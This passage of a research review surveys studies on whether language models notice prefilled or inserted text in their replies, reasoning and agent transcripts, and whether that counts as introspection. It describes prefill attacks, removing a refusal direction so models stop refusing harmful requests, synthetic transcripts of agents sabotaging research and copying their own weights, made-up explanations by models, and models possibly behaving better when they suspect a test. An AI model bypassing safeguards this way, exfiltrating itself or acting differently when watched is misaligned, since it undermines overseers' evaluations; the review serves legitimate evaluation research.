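Unlike the Claude experiment, this one also measures how often a model stands by replies it chose itself. The main results cover only requests where the prefill changed an automated judge's verdict on whether the reply was safe. On these, Qwen3-14B said it meant 86.8% of the replies it wrote without a prefill and 12.7% of its prefilled ones, a gap of 74.1 percentage points.

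The models always produced their most probable token, so each model's free reply is exactly what it would have said without the prefill. A model that reliably compared replies with a stored or recomputed intention should therefore have a gap close to 100 points.

| Model | Claims free replies | Claims prefilled replies | Recognition gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.5% | 6.6% | 7.9 |
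| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2% | 8.9% | 34.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.4% | 23.4% | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.2% | 5.9% | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.2% | 13.0% | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.8% | 12.7% | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.0% | 50.4% | 33.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.9% | 77.1% | −9.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 41.2% | 27.3% | 14.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45.1% | 28.0% | 17.1 |

The gaps were calculated from unrounded rates. On average, the models claimed 25.3% of the prefilled replies. Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-32B account for half of that average, and Qwen3-32B's rate is based on only 119 requests. A low claim rate also doesn't prove that a model recognized the replies as prefilled. Qwen3-4B disowned the most prefilled replies, but it also disowned 86% of its own.

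Models below 8 billion parameters were not reliably more willing to claim their own replies than prefilled ones. The gap was small in Llama and Qwen and reversed in Gemma, which was more willing to claim the prefilled replies. Larger models didn't always do better, since the gap for Llama-3.3-70B was 4.1 points with a standard error of 2.9. G. and Lindsey had more success with harmless prefills in a closely related 70B Llama, which they had told to look for prefills.

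Some open models may keep poor track of whose turn a message is in. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, asked 25 open models who had written a message. Only seven were clearly more likely to claim it when it appeared in the assistant's turn than when the same text appeared elsewhere. A model that fails this test has little basis for answering questions about what it meant, though the test doesn't measure prefill detection, because it counted any text in the assistant's turn as the model's own.

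The recognition gap is also limited because it mostly compares refusals with harmful replies, which differ in content as well as in who wrote the opening. A model could score well by standing by its refusals and objecting to harmful text, even if it had no information about what it was going to say.

### Reasons for disowning a reply

The explanations that models gave point towards objection. Nguyen and colleagues defined eight kinds of reason and had another model, DeepSeek V3.2, sort 6,767 answers in which a model disowned a prefilled reply. The most common reason differed by family:

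- Llama models cited their policies or ethical guidelines in 51.1% of cases.
- Gemma models blamed a failure of their safety protocols in 53.1%.
- Qwen models said in 53.6% that they hadn't intended the reply, without giving a more specific reason. In another 23.7% they called it hypothetical.

None of the eight reasons is the true explanation, that someone else wrote the opening. Only 0.4% of answers fell outside the eight, so the models seem almost never to have given it. Gemma-3-4B told a user that its "programming sometimes defaults to providing information, even if it's potentially harmful". Like Opus 4.1's reason for saying "bread", this explanation was made up.

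Some of the answers don't address the question. Llama-3.1-8B replied to one follow-up with "I cannot provide information or guidance on illegal or harmful activities", which counted as disowning. Qwen3-4B replied to another with "I do not create or generate explicit or inappropriate content", which counted as a claim. When the researchers sorted the claims in the same way, plain statements of intent made up 10.6% of Qwen's, 3.3% of Llama's and none of Gemma's. More than half of Gemma's claims included an apology.

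Those totals include cases where the model recovered from the opening and answered safely, and it could reasonably say it meant such a reply. The claim rate is also a rough measure, and a small difference between two models could come from how they phrase their answers.

### Removing the refusal direction

If models disown harmful replies through the same mechanism they use to refuse harmful requests, disabling refusal should change their answers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that removing one direction in activation space stops chat models from refusing most harmful requests, and that adding it makes them refuse harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues removed this direction from six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and repeated the experiment. The recognition gap fell to within 6 points of zero in all six.

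In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, this happened mainly because the models claimed more prefilled replies. Over the full set of requests, the share of prefilled replies that Qwen3-14B claimed rose from 42.1% to 73.6%, close to its new rate of 74.1% for free replies. By contrast, Gemma-3-12B claimed only about 18% of replies in both conditions.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the refusal mechanism accounts for most of the gap. But removing refusal also changes what a model would have said. A model that no longer refuses might well have written the harmful reply without any prefill, and would then be right to accept it. The reply would match the model's intention, whether stored or recomputed. The other explanations therefore predict the collapse of the gap, just as disapproval does.

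A more selective test would keep the original transcript and remove the direction only from the point where the user asks about the reply. Everything the model had computed earlier would stay the same, including any plan to refuse. A model that consulted such a plan should still disown the harmful reply, while one that was only expressing disapproval should stop. (One that recomputed its answer might stop too, since it would now work out that it would have complied.)

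Removing random directions also shrank the gap in three models, though it should have made little difference. Over all requests, and averaged across ten random directions, the gap fell from 27.6 to 10.9 points in Llama-3.1-8B and from 22.1 to 5.1 in Qwen3-8B, and it disappeared in Qwen3-14B. The clearest evidence that the refusal direction is special comes from Gemma-3-27B, where removing it cut the gap from 13.1 to 2.4 points, while removing a random direction left an average gap of 17.6. Neither kind of removal changed the models' scores on a general-knowledge test much, so the recognition gap seems unusually easy to disturb.

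The scope of the refusal direction is also unclear. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, such as declining a dangerous request and declining a question that treats the model as human. Strengthening any of them increased refusals of every kind. "Did you mean to say that?" arguably treats the model as human, so interfering with refusal could change the answer for reasons unrelated to harm.

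Removing the refusal direction improved performance on another test of self-report, in which researchers asked Gemma-3-27B whether it detected an injected concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that the model's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers suspect that refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts.

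The two findings may fit together because a model without refusal may be more likely to say that it had a thought or an intention, which is usually correct after an injection and usually wrong after a harmful prefill. This explanation fits the Llama and Qwen results better than those for Gemma-3-27B, which claimed fewer of its own replies after refusal was removed. In any case, a change that improves one kind of self-report and worsens another is a reason to doubt that both tests measure a single ability.

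### A harmless opening in the wrong place

Changing the prefill instead of the model is a cleaner way to test whether models disown replies only because they disapprove of them. Nguyen and colleagues took each model's own answers to general-knowledge questions about topics such as photosynthesis and the printing press. They cut each answer to the length of the harmful opening and used it to begin the reply to a harmful request. Such an opening is harmless, but it is unrelated to the request and the model wouldn't have chosen it. A model should therefore accept the opening if it disowns only what it disapproves of, but not if it checks for consistency.

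The table gives claim rates for all requests, including those where the harmful opening did not affect the reply's safety.

| Model | Free reply | Harmful opening | Off-topic opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.2% | 28.5% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.7% | 40.6% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.9% | 42.1% | 84.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.5% | 27.4% | 21.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48.5% | 35.4% | 14.2% |

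Both Qwen models accepted the off-topic replies as readily as their own refusals. This is hard to reconcile with any consistency check, because a passage on photosynthesis matches neither the request nor an intention to refuse, whether stored or recomputed. Qwen3-14B had the largest recognition gap of the ten models, but that gap apparently had little to do with recognising a prefill.

Measurements inside the models support this reading. At the end of the follow-up question, activity along the refusal direction was 22% stronger in Qwen3-8B after a prefilled reply than after a free one, and 9% stronger in Qwen3-14B. Llama-3.1-8B and the two larger Gemma models showed no such difference.

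Another possible explanation for Qwen's answers is that it might judge that it meant an irrelevant reply because changing the subject is a way to avoid the request. The study can't rule this out because all of its requests came from safety tests. A further test could put the photosynthesis passage after an ordinary question, such as how clocks work, which Qwen would have no reason to avoid.

Both Gemma models, by contrast, disowned the off-topic replies more often than the harmful ones, and Gemma-3-27B's claim rate was 34 points lower for off-topic replies than for its free replies. Disapproval can't explain this, and neither can an unfamiliar style, since each model had written the off-topic text itself in another conversation. Gemma must be responding to some mismatch, as Claude presumably does with "bread", though it could be a mismatch with a plan or just with the request. Llama-3.1-8B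 falls in between, as about half of its gap remained when the opening was harmless.

### Asking about tampering instead

In separate runs, the user asked, "Did anyone tamper with your response?" Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B denied it, which counts as claiming the reply, at least 99.9% of the time, with or without a prefill. So Qwen3-14B said that most of the harmful replies were unintended, but also that nobody had tampered with them.

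Those answers don't strictly contradict each other, since people can say things by accident without anyone interfering. But someone had interfered with the reply, and a mismatch between it and an earlier plan would have been evidence of that. Either Qwen had no such evidence or it didn't check for any when asked about tampering.

Llama-3.1-8B did somewhat better, denying tampering for 97.5% of its free replies and 83.4% of its prefilled ones. Gemma-3-12B denied it for 88.3% and 70.9%, respectively. On the largest of the four request sets, Gemma-3-27B was more likely to report tampering for replies it had written freely than for prefilled ones.

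The wording probably matters because each question prompts a different kind of answer. "Was it an accident?" invites an apology, which chat models give easily. "Did anyone tamper?" suggests a possible security problem, and a model may have learned to reassure users about those. Nguyen and colleagues say they can't tell whether the difference comes from the design of the question or from safety training.

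Instructions about personality also had a large effect. When a system prompt described the model as "a gullible, insecure, and eager-to-please assistant", the intention gap shrank to between −2.9 and 2.7 points in all five models tested. Llama-3.1-8B then claimed to have meant only about 8% of replies, whether or not they were prefilled. The Qwen models still almost always denied tampering. These results show that the answers can change a lot while the evidence about authorship stays the same. They don't show that the models had no stored intention, because an insecure character might fail to report one.

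Models also have trouble noticing changes to their written reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that models detected such changes with very modest accuracy, and were about as good at spotting them in another model's reasoning as in their own. If the models had been comparing the text with a private record of what they meant to write, they should have done better on their own reasoning.

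### Training models to give the right answer

Nguyen and colleagues next fine-tuned nine of the models to claim their free replies and disown the prefilled ones. They tried three methods, based on correct examples, on rewards, and on pairs of better and worse answers. They then tested the models on 584 requests from a collection they hadn't used in training.

All three methods widened the gap between how often a model claimed its own replies and how often it claimed prefilled ones, in every model with at least 8 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gap grew from 20.7 points to between 63.0 and 67.0, depending on the method. Most of the increase came from the model claiming its own replies more often, with the rate rising from 39.9% to between 71% and 80%. Its claim rate for prefilled replies had little room to fall because it started at 19.2%.

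None of this carried over to the question about tampering. In the same model, the tampering gap fell from 12.7 points to 5.3 or less, depending on the method, and Gemma-3-12B's gap also shrank. A model that had learned to detect prefills should have improved on both questions, so the training seems to have taught only a way of answering one of them.

A model could give the right answer by judging the content, because the replies it was supposed to claim were mostly refusals and those it was supposed to disown were mostly harmful. Adding harmless prefills to the training data, and unprefilled replies that the model might be inclined to apologise for, would have made this shortcut less useful. The training also made most of the models more likely to continue a harmful prefill.

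### Disapproval and the "bread" result

A person who regrets a remark may say "I didn't mean that" without remembering what they had planned to say. Qwen's answers about harmful replies look similar. Qwen says whether it meant a reply, but its answer tracks whether the reply's content is acceptable.

Claude has no obvious reason to disapprove of "bread", so this explanation doesn't apply directly to Lindsey's experiment. The control condition is more relevant. When asked the same question about replies they had written freely, Llama-3.1-8B failed to claim 44% of them and Gemma-3-12B failed to claim 62%. If Claude fails to claim its own replies at a similar rate, its apology for "bread" is little evidence of whether it had planned to say the word.

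Lindsey's comparison between matching and random concepts holds up better, because disapproval wouldn't make one matter more than the other. Nguyen and colleagues injected no concepts, so their study doesn't test that result.

The two methods would combine well in Gemma-3-27B. A researcher could prefill the passage on photosynthesis, which the model usually disowns, and inject the concept of photosynthesis into the user's request. If Gemma then accepted the passage, this would show the effect with harmless content, in a model that anyone can examine and for which we already know how often it claims the replies it writes freely.

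Model size also limits the comparison, since a weakness in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters may not exist in a model as capable as Opus 4.1. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models detect inserted text more often than chance, though they sometimes rely on superficial cues such as style and formatting.

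## How often frontier models notice inserted replies

When a model disowns a harmful reply, it may only be objecting to the content. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan, Africa and colleagues used harmless content instead. They asked models to choose between things like tea and coffee, inserted text that argued for one option, and recorded whether each model went along with the text and whether it could tell that someone had inserted it.

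### Questions with a settled answer

GPT-5 wrote the questions, on subjects such as food, hobbies and travel, and was told to avoid politics, ethics and anything with a correct answer. These limits were meant to keep out refusals and opinions that a model might reject only because they don't suit its character. Removing near-duplicates left 1,527 questions.

The researchers asked each model every question in seven wordings that pressed for a choice, such as "If you had to choose, coffee or tea?", and kept a question only if the model made the same choice all seven times. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5 and 346 for DeepSeek V3. The filter provides good evidence of what a model would have said without interference, which Lindsey's "bread" experiment lacks. But it also gave each model a different set of questions, so small differences between models' results mean little.

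Eight models accepted prefills and had enough stable preferences to test: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3.

### Where the text goes

The researchers inserted text in three places:

- **Reasoning:** The model's reasoning begins with inserted text that stops in the middle of a sentence. The model continues the reasoning and then answers.
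- **Start of the answer:** The reply begins with about 25 inserted words, and the model writes the rest.
- **Earlier turn:** The conversation contains a complete inserted reply, after which the user asks for one final answer.

The researchers couldn't insert text into the hidden reasoning of closed models such as Claude, so they opened a block of reasoning in the visible reply, where these models don't normally reason.

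The inserted text argued for or against the model's usual choice. In the main results, the tested model had written this text itself in a separate conversation, where the researchers told it which side to take. "Not me" is still the right answer because the model didn't write the text in the current conversation, but the style is closer to its own than another writer's would be.

### Detection and resistance

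To measure detection, the researchers told the model after it replied that some of its earlier content might be a prefill, and asked whether it had written everything. It had to answer "me" or "not me" immediately. Lindsey asked about intention instead of authorship.

A model could catch every insertion by always answering "not me", so the researchers used balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to inserted and untouched text:

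balanced accuracy = ½ [P("not me" | inserted text) + P("me" | own text)]

A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Opus 4.5 detected 35% of insertions and never disowned its own untouched replies, so it scores (35 + 100)/2, or about 68%.

Resistance means the model's final answer differs from the position in the inserted text, whether or not the model comments on it. In one trial, the inserted reasoning favoured knitting a scarf over folding origami. Opus 4.5 finished the sentence by agreeing that yarn might be more enjoyable than paper, then chose origami.

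The table shows what Opus 4.5 did when the inserted text opposed its usual choice.

| Where the text goes | Answers "not me" | Answers "not me" but had followed the text | Answers "me" but had resisted the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 resisted 48.6% of the insertions in its reasoning. Sonnet 4.5 was better at detection. It flagged 89% of opposing insertions in its reasoning and 66% of those at the start of its answer, with false-alarm rates of 4% or less. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the three open models almost never answered "not me".

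These rates depend heavily on the question. Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the altered reasoning under the strongest prompting. When it could think before answering, its balanced accuracy was 96% for opposing insertions in the reasoning. For those in an earlier turn, thinking raised its balanced accuracy from near chance to around 70%. Accuracy fell everywhere when the question asked whether the model had written every word but didn't mention prefill attacks. The result for "bread" might therefore have been different if Lindsey had told Claude about prefilling.

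### Does noticing lead to resisting?

Across all models, places and directions, the correlation between balanced accuracy and resistance was only 0.08. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two are partly separate. The table supports this, since one occurred without the other in 32% to 40% of trials.

However, that correlation compares rates between groups of trials, so it doesn't show that noticing and resisting are unrelated within a trial. The first row of the table suggests they are related. Opus 4.5 had resisted about two thirds of the insertions it flagged in its reasoning (23 of every 34), but fewer than two fifths of those it didn't flag (25 of every 66).

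This doesn't show that noticing caused the resistance, because the model is asked about authorship only after it has replied, when it can already read its own change of mind. In one case, Opus 4.5 took the reversal itself as a sign of tampering, pointing out that its reasoning favoured a saltwater aquarium but its answer was freshwater.

When Opus 4.5 resisted an inserted answer without recognising that it was inserted, it sometimes treated that answer as its own. After an inserted reply favoured open-plan offices, it chose a private nook and explained, "My first answer leaned toward what sounds good socially." Opus 4.5 hadn't written that first answer, so its explanation was made up, like the reason Opus 4.1 gave for "bread".

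Resistance doesn't require a stored intention either, since a model can recompute its choice from the question. Opus 4.5 resisted more often on questions where its preference was more consistent, as expected if it was recomputing its choice, but its detection rate hardly changed.

### Style and preference

To separate the effect of style from that of content, the researchers had four other models rephrase the inserted text while keeping its position and arguments. Rephrasing multiplied the odds of detection (the probability of detection divided by the probability of no detection) by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5. It had no effect on detection by Gemini 3 Flash and little consistent effect on resistance in any model.

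When an inserted reply argued against the model's preference instead of for it, the odds of detection were about 1.7 times as high in Claude models, though the result for Haiku could be chance. In Gemini 3 Flash, they were 3.7 times as high. The effect on resistance was much larger, multiplying the odds by between 6.5 and 32.4 across the eight models.

That last result is less informative than it looks, because resistance in those trials is bound to be rare. A model that resists text supporting its usual choice must abandon a preference it expressed seven times out of seven. The rephrasing result is better evidence that resistance doesn't depend on recognising the writer.

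In the most revealing test, the researchers showed the tested model five of its own ordinary replies to imitate before it wrote the text for insertion. Opus 4.5's detection rate then fell from 34% to 6% for text inserted in its reasoning, and from 35% and 9% to zero for the other two places. Sonnet 4.5's rate for reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. Resistance also fell, but by less.

The imitations still supported the option that the model normally rejects. If Opus 4.5 had answered "not me" because it remembered intending to choose origami, a better imitation of its style should have made little difference. A stored intention might also cover a reply's phrasing, in which case imitation would reduce the mismatch. But the simpler explanation is that Claude compares the text with how it usually writes, as in the earlier authorship tests.

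Opus 4.5's explanations mostly fit this. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort the reasons in 2,322 traces where Opus 4.5 had detected an insertion. When the inserted text was at the start of an answer, Opus usually compared it with its own general character. 77% of these traces mentioned a mismatch in voice, and 57% mentioned claims that Opus wouldn't make, such as having enjoyed the taste of a sweet.

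For altered reasoning, 97% mentioned an unusual structure, chiefly the visible tag that opens the reasoning block. In the published examples, though, Opus 4.5's untouched replies contain the same tag. If all the untouched replies did, Opus can't have used the tag to identify the altered ones, because it would have disowned its own replies too. It may have cited the most obvious oddity while responding to something else.

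Some models fail to flag even extreme differences in style. When the researchers rewrote the insertions in pirate dialect, Opus 4.5 flagged 93% of them, while Qwen3-coder flagged 0.1% and DeepSeek V3 none. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1% of texts in all capitals but 96% of those in a babyish internet style. A model can therefore have a low detection rate because it strongly tends to answer "me" or because it can't recognise the difference.

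The researchers also tried 331 questions about ethics and about traits such as seeking power. Opus 4.5 resisted 87% of opposing insertions in its reasoning, compared with 49% on the harmless questions, but its balanced accuracy fell from 67% to 53%. When it objected openly, it blamed a leading question or called the inserted answer its own mistake. Disapproval didn't lead Opus 4.5 to say that someone else had written the reply, though it may lead models to say they didn't mean a harmful one.

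### Agents and their past actions

Models increasingly work as agents that take many steps with software tools, so their side of a conversation can include a long record of actions. Some safety evaluations start a model partway through a record of bad behaviour and test whether it continues. Wang and colleagues did this with 500 synthetic transcripts in which an agent, for example, sabotaged research or copied its own weights to another computer. After the model took its next step, they asked it whether it had produced the earlier messages.

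Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts, far above its rate for harmless preferences. The researchers couldn't readily get Opus 4.5 to produce equally bad behaviour of its own, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare this with, and a model that denied responsibility for anything terrible would get the same score.

Harmless transcripts allow a proper comparison. Six models worked on software bugs from the SWE-bench benchmark, did other agent tasks and held ordinary chats. Each model then judged its own transcripts and the other models' transcripts, with the question worded four ways, though the researchers didn't ask Claude models to tell their own work from other Claude models' work. The table gives balanced accuracy for three of the six models on two kinds of transcript.

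| Transcripts | Wording of the question | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software bugs | Mentions insertion | 80.0% | 54.3% | 41.0% |
| Software bugs | Doesn't mention insertion | 53.7% | 52.7% | 42.2% |
| Software bugs | Asks the model to reason first | 52.2% | 78.0% | 55.0% |
| Software bugs | Explains prefills and lists signs | 76.7% | 86.3% | 58.2% |
| Chats | Mentions insertion | 52.3% | 49.8% | 74.0% |
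| Chats | Explains prefills and lists signs | 52.3% | 58.7% | 72.9% |

The Claude models did better on software bugs, and GPT-5.2 did better on chats. A general ability to recognise one's own past actions shouldn't vary this much with the task, or drop from 80% to 52% because the model is invited to reason first. The models seem to be using whatever clues they find in each kind of transcript.

Some models use success as a clue to authorship. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a transcript as their own when the bug fix had worked. Gemini claimed a successful fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the words "I remember the whole thinking process", although it had no such memory. Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all of the bug transcripts, including most of its own successful fixes.

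Another clue came from the researchers' software, which sometimes added a tag containing an internal identifier when it reloaded GPT-5.2's saved messages. The tested model could see the tag, but people viewing the transcript couldn't. Opus 4.5 correctly cited these tags as evidence that it hadn't written the messages, but this didn't involve remembering or recognising its own work. Leaving the tags in changed its rate of attribution on chats by 24 percentage points. On software bugs, the rate moved about 8 points in the opposite direction, but with only 47 transcripts in each condition, that could easily be chance.

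### Replaced turns and unprompted remarks

Another experiment gave 14 models the same conversations, so that differences between the models' own transcripts couldn't affect the comparison. The researchers took 198 conversations from two public collections and replaced one assistant turn in each with text from another source. The models rated how likely it was that the turn came from a different source than the rest.

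The score is the probability that a model rates a random replacement as more suspicious than a random original, so guessing gives 0.5. Opus 4.6 scored 0.80, GPT-5.2 scored 0.66, and GPT-4.1 Mini scored only 0.34 because it tended to rate the originals as more suspicious. Scores depended little on which model had written the replacement. The tested model hadn't written the original turns either, so it had no stored intention to check them against and needed only to notice that one turn was inconsistent with the others.

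When the user simply asked the models to continue, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned tampering, and each did so in fewer than 1% of conversations. In one conversation about Holocaust denial, the inserted turn was about a programming tool. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the probability of tampering at 100% when asked, but when told to continue, it carried on as if the inserted turn weren't there. *Prefill awareness*, by Africa, Souly and colleagues, had already described the ability in March 2026 as shallow and inconsistent across models and datasets.

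### Edits to written reasoning

The 95% detection rate for Opus 4.5's altered reasoning seems to conflict with earlier results. Napa and colleagues describe an informal 2025 study by Cywiński and colleagues, who edited the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on math problems. The models rarely remarked on the edits, but were more likely to notice those that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision.

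In a follow-up, Napa and colleagues tested four open models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, on science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Without a warning that someone might have changed their reasoning, the models performed at chance. With a warning, most results for the science and general-knowledge questions were still not significantly better than chance, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning.

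Of the edits, models were best at spotting an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest. When told that the reasoning contained an inserted step, they identified it 42.5% to 89.5% of the time on general-knowledge questions. For a deleted or paraphrased step, the rate was in the low single digits. Detection fell below chance in another test, where the inserted sentence was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step.

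Differences between the models and the tasks help reconcile these findings. The open models in the preference study also did badly, so part of the difference is between Claude and other models. Napa and colleagues often changed a small part of the reasoning or replaced it with another attempt at the same problem, while the preference study inserted reasoning that pushed Opus 4.5 towards an option it had consistently rejected. That reasoning was also in the visible reply, where it looked out of place.

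The successful detections in both studies also rely on similar evidence. Kimi K2.5 noticed a missing step because the reasoning went through the answer options in order and skipped one. Any reader could have found that gap, which fits Napa and colleagues' finding that models do about as well on other models' reasoning as on their own.

### Consequences for evaluations

Researchers use prefills in evaluations to put a model in a situation it would rarely reach by itself. If the model recognises the situation as artificial, it may behave better than it would in a real one. In the test with misaligned agents, GPT-5.2 declined to continue the bad behaviour about 94% of the time. That could mean that it corrects its own misconduct, that it took the misconduct for someone else's, or that it suspected a test.

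Models that detect a replaced turn when asked usually don't mention it otherwise, so counting unprompted remarks underestimates how often they notice. Asking directly could overestimate it, because the question may make a model suspicious of text it had accepted until then. Warning Opus 4.5 about prefills at the start raised its detection of opposing insertions by 24 to 28 percentage points and its resistance to them by 17 to 45 points. With the warning, Opus 4.5 also departed from its usual answer in 12% of untouched conversations with an earlier turn, up from 1% without it.

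Resistance can distort an evaluation even if the model never notices the prefill. If half the inserted reasoning fails to change the model's usual answer, the evaluation isn't testing the state the researchers meant to create. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting detection and resistance separately and making prefills more realistic. Their results also suggest writing prefills in the tested model's own style, including its untouched transcripts as controls, and checking the raw requests for hidden tags.

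Imitating the tested model's style could also show whether awareness of the prefill is inflating a safety score. Researchers could run the misaligned-agent test on each transcript twice, once in its original style and once rewritten in the tested model's style. If the model detected the rewritten prefills much less often but still declined to continue as often, its good behaviour would be unlikely to come from recognising the prefill. If it began to continue the misconduct, the original score was probably too high.

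The newest models in the study, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, are no longer their developers' most capable. Later models may detect more insertions, because style is a strong cue for Claude and Opus 5.5 is very good at telling which company's model wrote a text. But outside researchers can't repeat the whole preference test on current Claude models, because these accept only complete inserted turns. Opus 4.5 detected this kind of insertion least often.

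## Whether checking a reply against earlier activations is introspection

Lindsey presents the "bread" result as a case of introspection. The label matters in practice because if a model can introspect on what it meant, people could learn something from its answer that isn't in the transcript. Anyone who reads the conversation could judge whether a word fits, so the answer would add little if that is all the model is doing.

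Definitions of introspection differ in how much they demand. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, ask for little: a self-report counts if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause it. Lindsey sets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the model's description of its state is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different description.
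- Internality: this influence doesn't run through the model's earlier output, where anyone could read it.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers that it is in the state, and the description comes from this recognition instead of directly from the state.

To explain the last criterion, Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that make it likely to say "love". The model might begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because of the stimulation. The sentence would be true, but the model would not have recognized its state until it said the word.

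### Whether the acceptance is true

When Opus 4.1 says it meant to say "bread", its answer implies that it was inclined to say the word before the reply began, that this inclination produced the word, and that the word was its own. After an injection, the first claim may be true, but the other two are false because Lindsey picked the word at random and wrote it into the reply.

The case for calling the answer accurate depends on that first claim. The user assumes that the model said the word and asks only whether it meant to. Even a model with perfect access to its earlier activations might find a strong inclination towards "bread", see "bread" in its reply and conclude that it had meant to say it. Similarly, a driver who planned to turn left and felt the car turn left would be right about the plan even if a passenger had grabbed the wheel.

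But if the driver then said "I turned left on purpose", that would be false. Saying that you meant a remark normally implies that your intention led to it, and here no intention of the model's led to the reply. It is also doubtful that the injected state was an intention at all, since Lindsey added it to the user's sentence.

When the model accepts the prefilled word as its own, it is wrong about who wrote it. It may also be wrong about the state that the injection altered, since the injections that most often made Opus 4.1 name the word did little to make it accept the word.

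The usual apology is accurate, but a model that always answered "accident" would do just as well in this experiment.

### The other three criteria

The injection is good evidence of grounding in one respect, because it changes only the activations. But the criterion requires the answer to depend on the state it describes. "I meant to say that" describes an intention, so the answer doesn't meet the criterion if the vector changed only what the sentence seemed to be about. The later experiments that replaced Llama's cached request have the same ambiguity.

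The result most clearly meets the criterion of internality, because the earlier outputs are the same in both runs. But this applies only to the change in the answer. Lindsey's example of a report that fails the criterion is a model that notices from its unusual earlier replies that it has been jailbroken. A model that reads "bread" after a sentence about a clock and calls it an accident could also be judging from the text.

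Lindsey says that none of the experiments directly demonstrates a metacognitive representation. The indirect evidence comes from questions whose answers the injected concept can't produce by itself. Injecting "bread" might make a model say "bread", but saying "yes, I meant that" takes a further step. However, that step could be a comparison between the word and the context, and detecting a match between them doesn't require the model to represent its own thought. To meet the criterion, researchers would have to find a representation of "I was going to say bread" inside the model that is distinct from "this sentence calls for bread".

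The strongest point for Lindsey is that the user asks an everyday question, not one about the model's inner states. A model that has only learned to sound introspective when asked about introspection has no cue to do so here. If it still uses earlier activations, it does so because they help answer the question. The timing control also supports Lindsey, because it suggests that activations from before the reply matter.

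Lindsey would reserve "introspection" for access to internal states, and use "self-modelling" or "self-simulation" when a model works out how it would respond to a situation. In this usage, a model that looks up a stored intention is introspecting, while one that recomputes what it would have said is closer to simulating itself. The prefill results don't show which of these Opus 4.1 does.

### What an outsider could work out

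In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that Comsa and Shanahan's definition of introspection is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person correctly reports a fever, and the fever caused the report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer.

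Song and colleagues require privileged access for introspection. A process qualifies only if it gives more reliable information about the system's internal states than someone without special knowledge of the situation could get from any process using the same amount of computation or less.

They tested this with sampling temperature, which makes text more random as it rises. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*) and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always answered "high" when they had been asked for a "crazy" sentence and "low" when they had been asked for a factual one. They were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from its text, and did no better than chance at either.

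By this standard, the apology for a random "bread" isn't introspection, because another model or a person could easily reach the same verdict by reading the transcript.

An outsider with only the transcript can't tell the injected runs from the others. Someone with access to the activations could measure the bread component with little computation, but would need special knowledge of where to look and which vector to look for. The change in the model's answer therefore seems to meet the condition, provided the answer is about the altered state. Lindsey finds this definition more compelling than Comsa and Shanahan's, but relates it to the test in which models report injected thoughts, not to the one with prefilled words.

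But the injection makes the condition easy to meet, because it creates a state that the text doesn't reveal. A harder test is whether a model without an injection judges its own intentions better than a different model does. Researchers could prefill words that any reader would find plausible, half of them the model's usual answers and half answers it almost never gives. They could then ask the model and several others whether the assistant had meant each word. If the model did better than the others, it would be using something they lacked.

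*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) suggests a similar control for another kind of self-report, which would involve training a separate model to predict the first one's answers. If the first model did better than the separate one, the result would still need careful interpretation because, as Lindsey notes, Song and others found that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and a model is most similar to itself.

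### A process about another process

Even privileged access isn't enough for Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. They write *t* for the text, *h(t)* for the activations it produces and *y* for whatever the model has to report. Privileged access then means that the text tells an observer little about *y*, while the activations tell a lot:

I(t; y) is low and I(h(t); y) is high

*I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the "bread" experiment, let *y* be whether the researcher injected the matching concept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model accepts the word in 60% of trials with the injection and 20% without, and that there are equally many of each. The text says nothing about which kind of trial it is, so it carries 0 bits. The model's answer carries:

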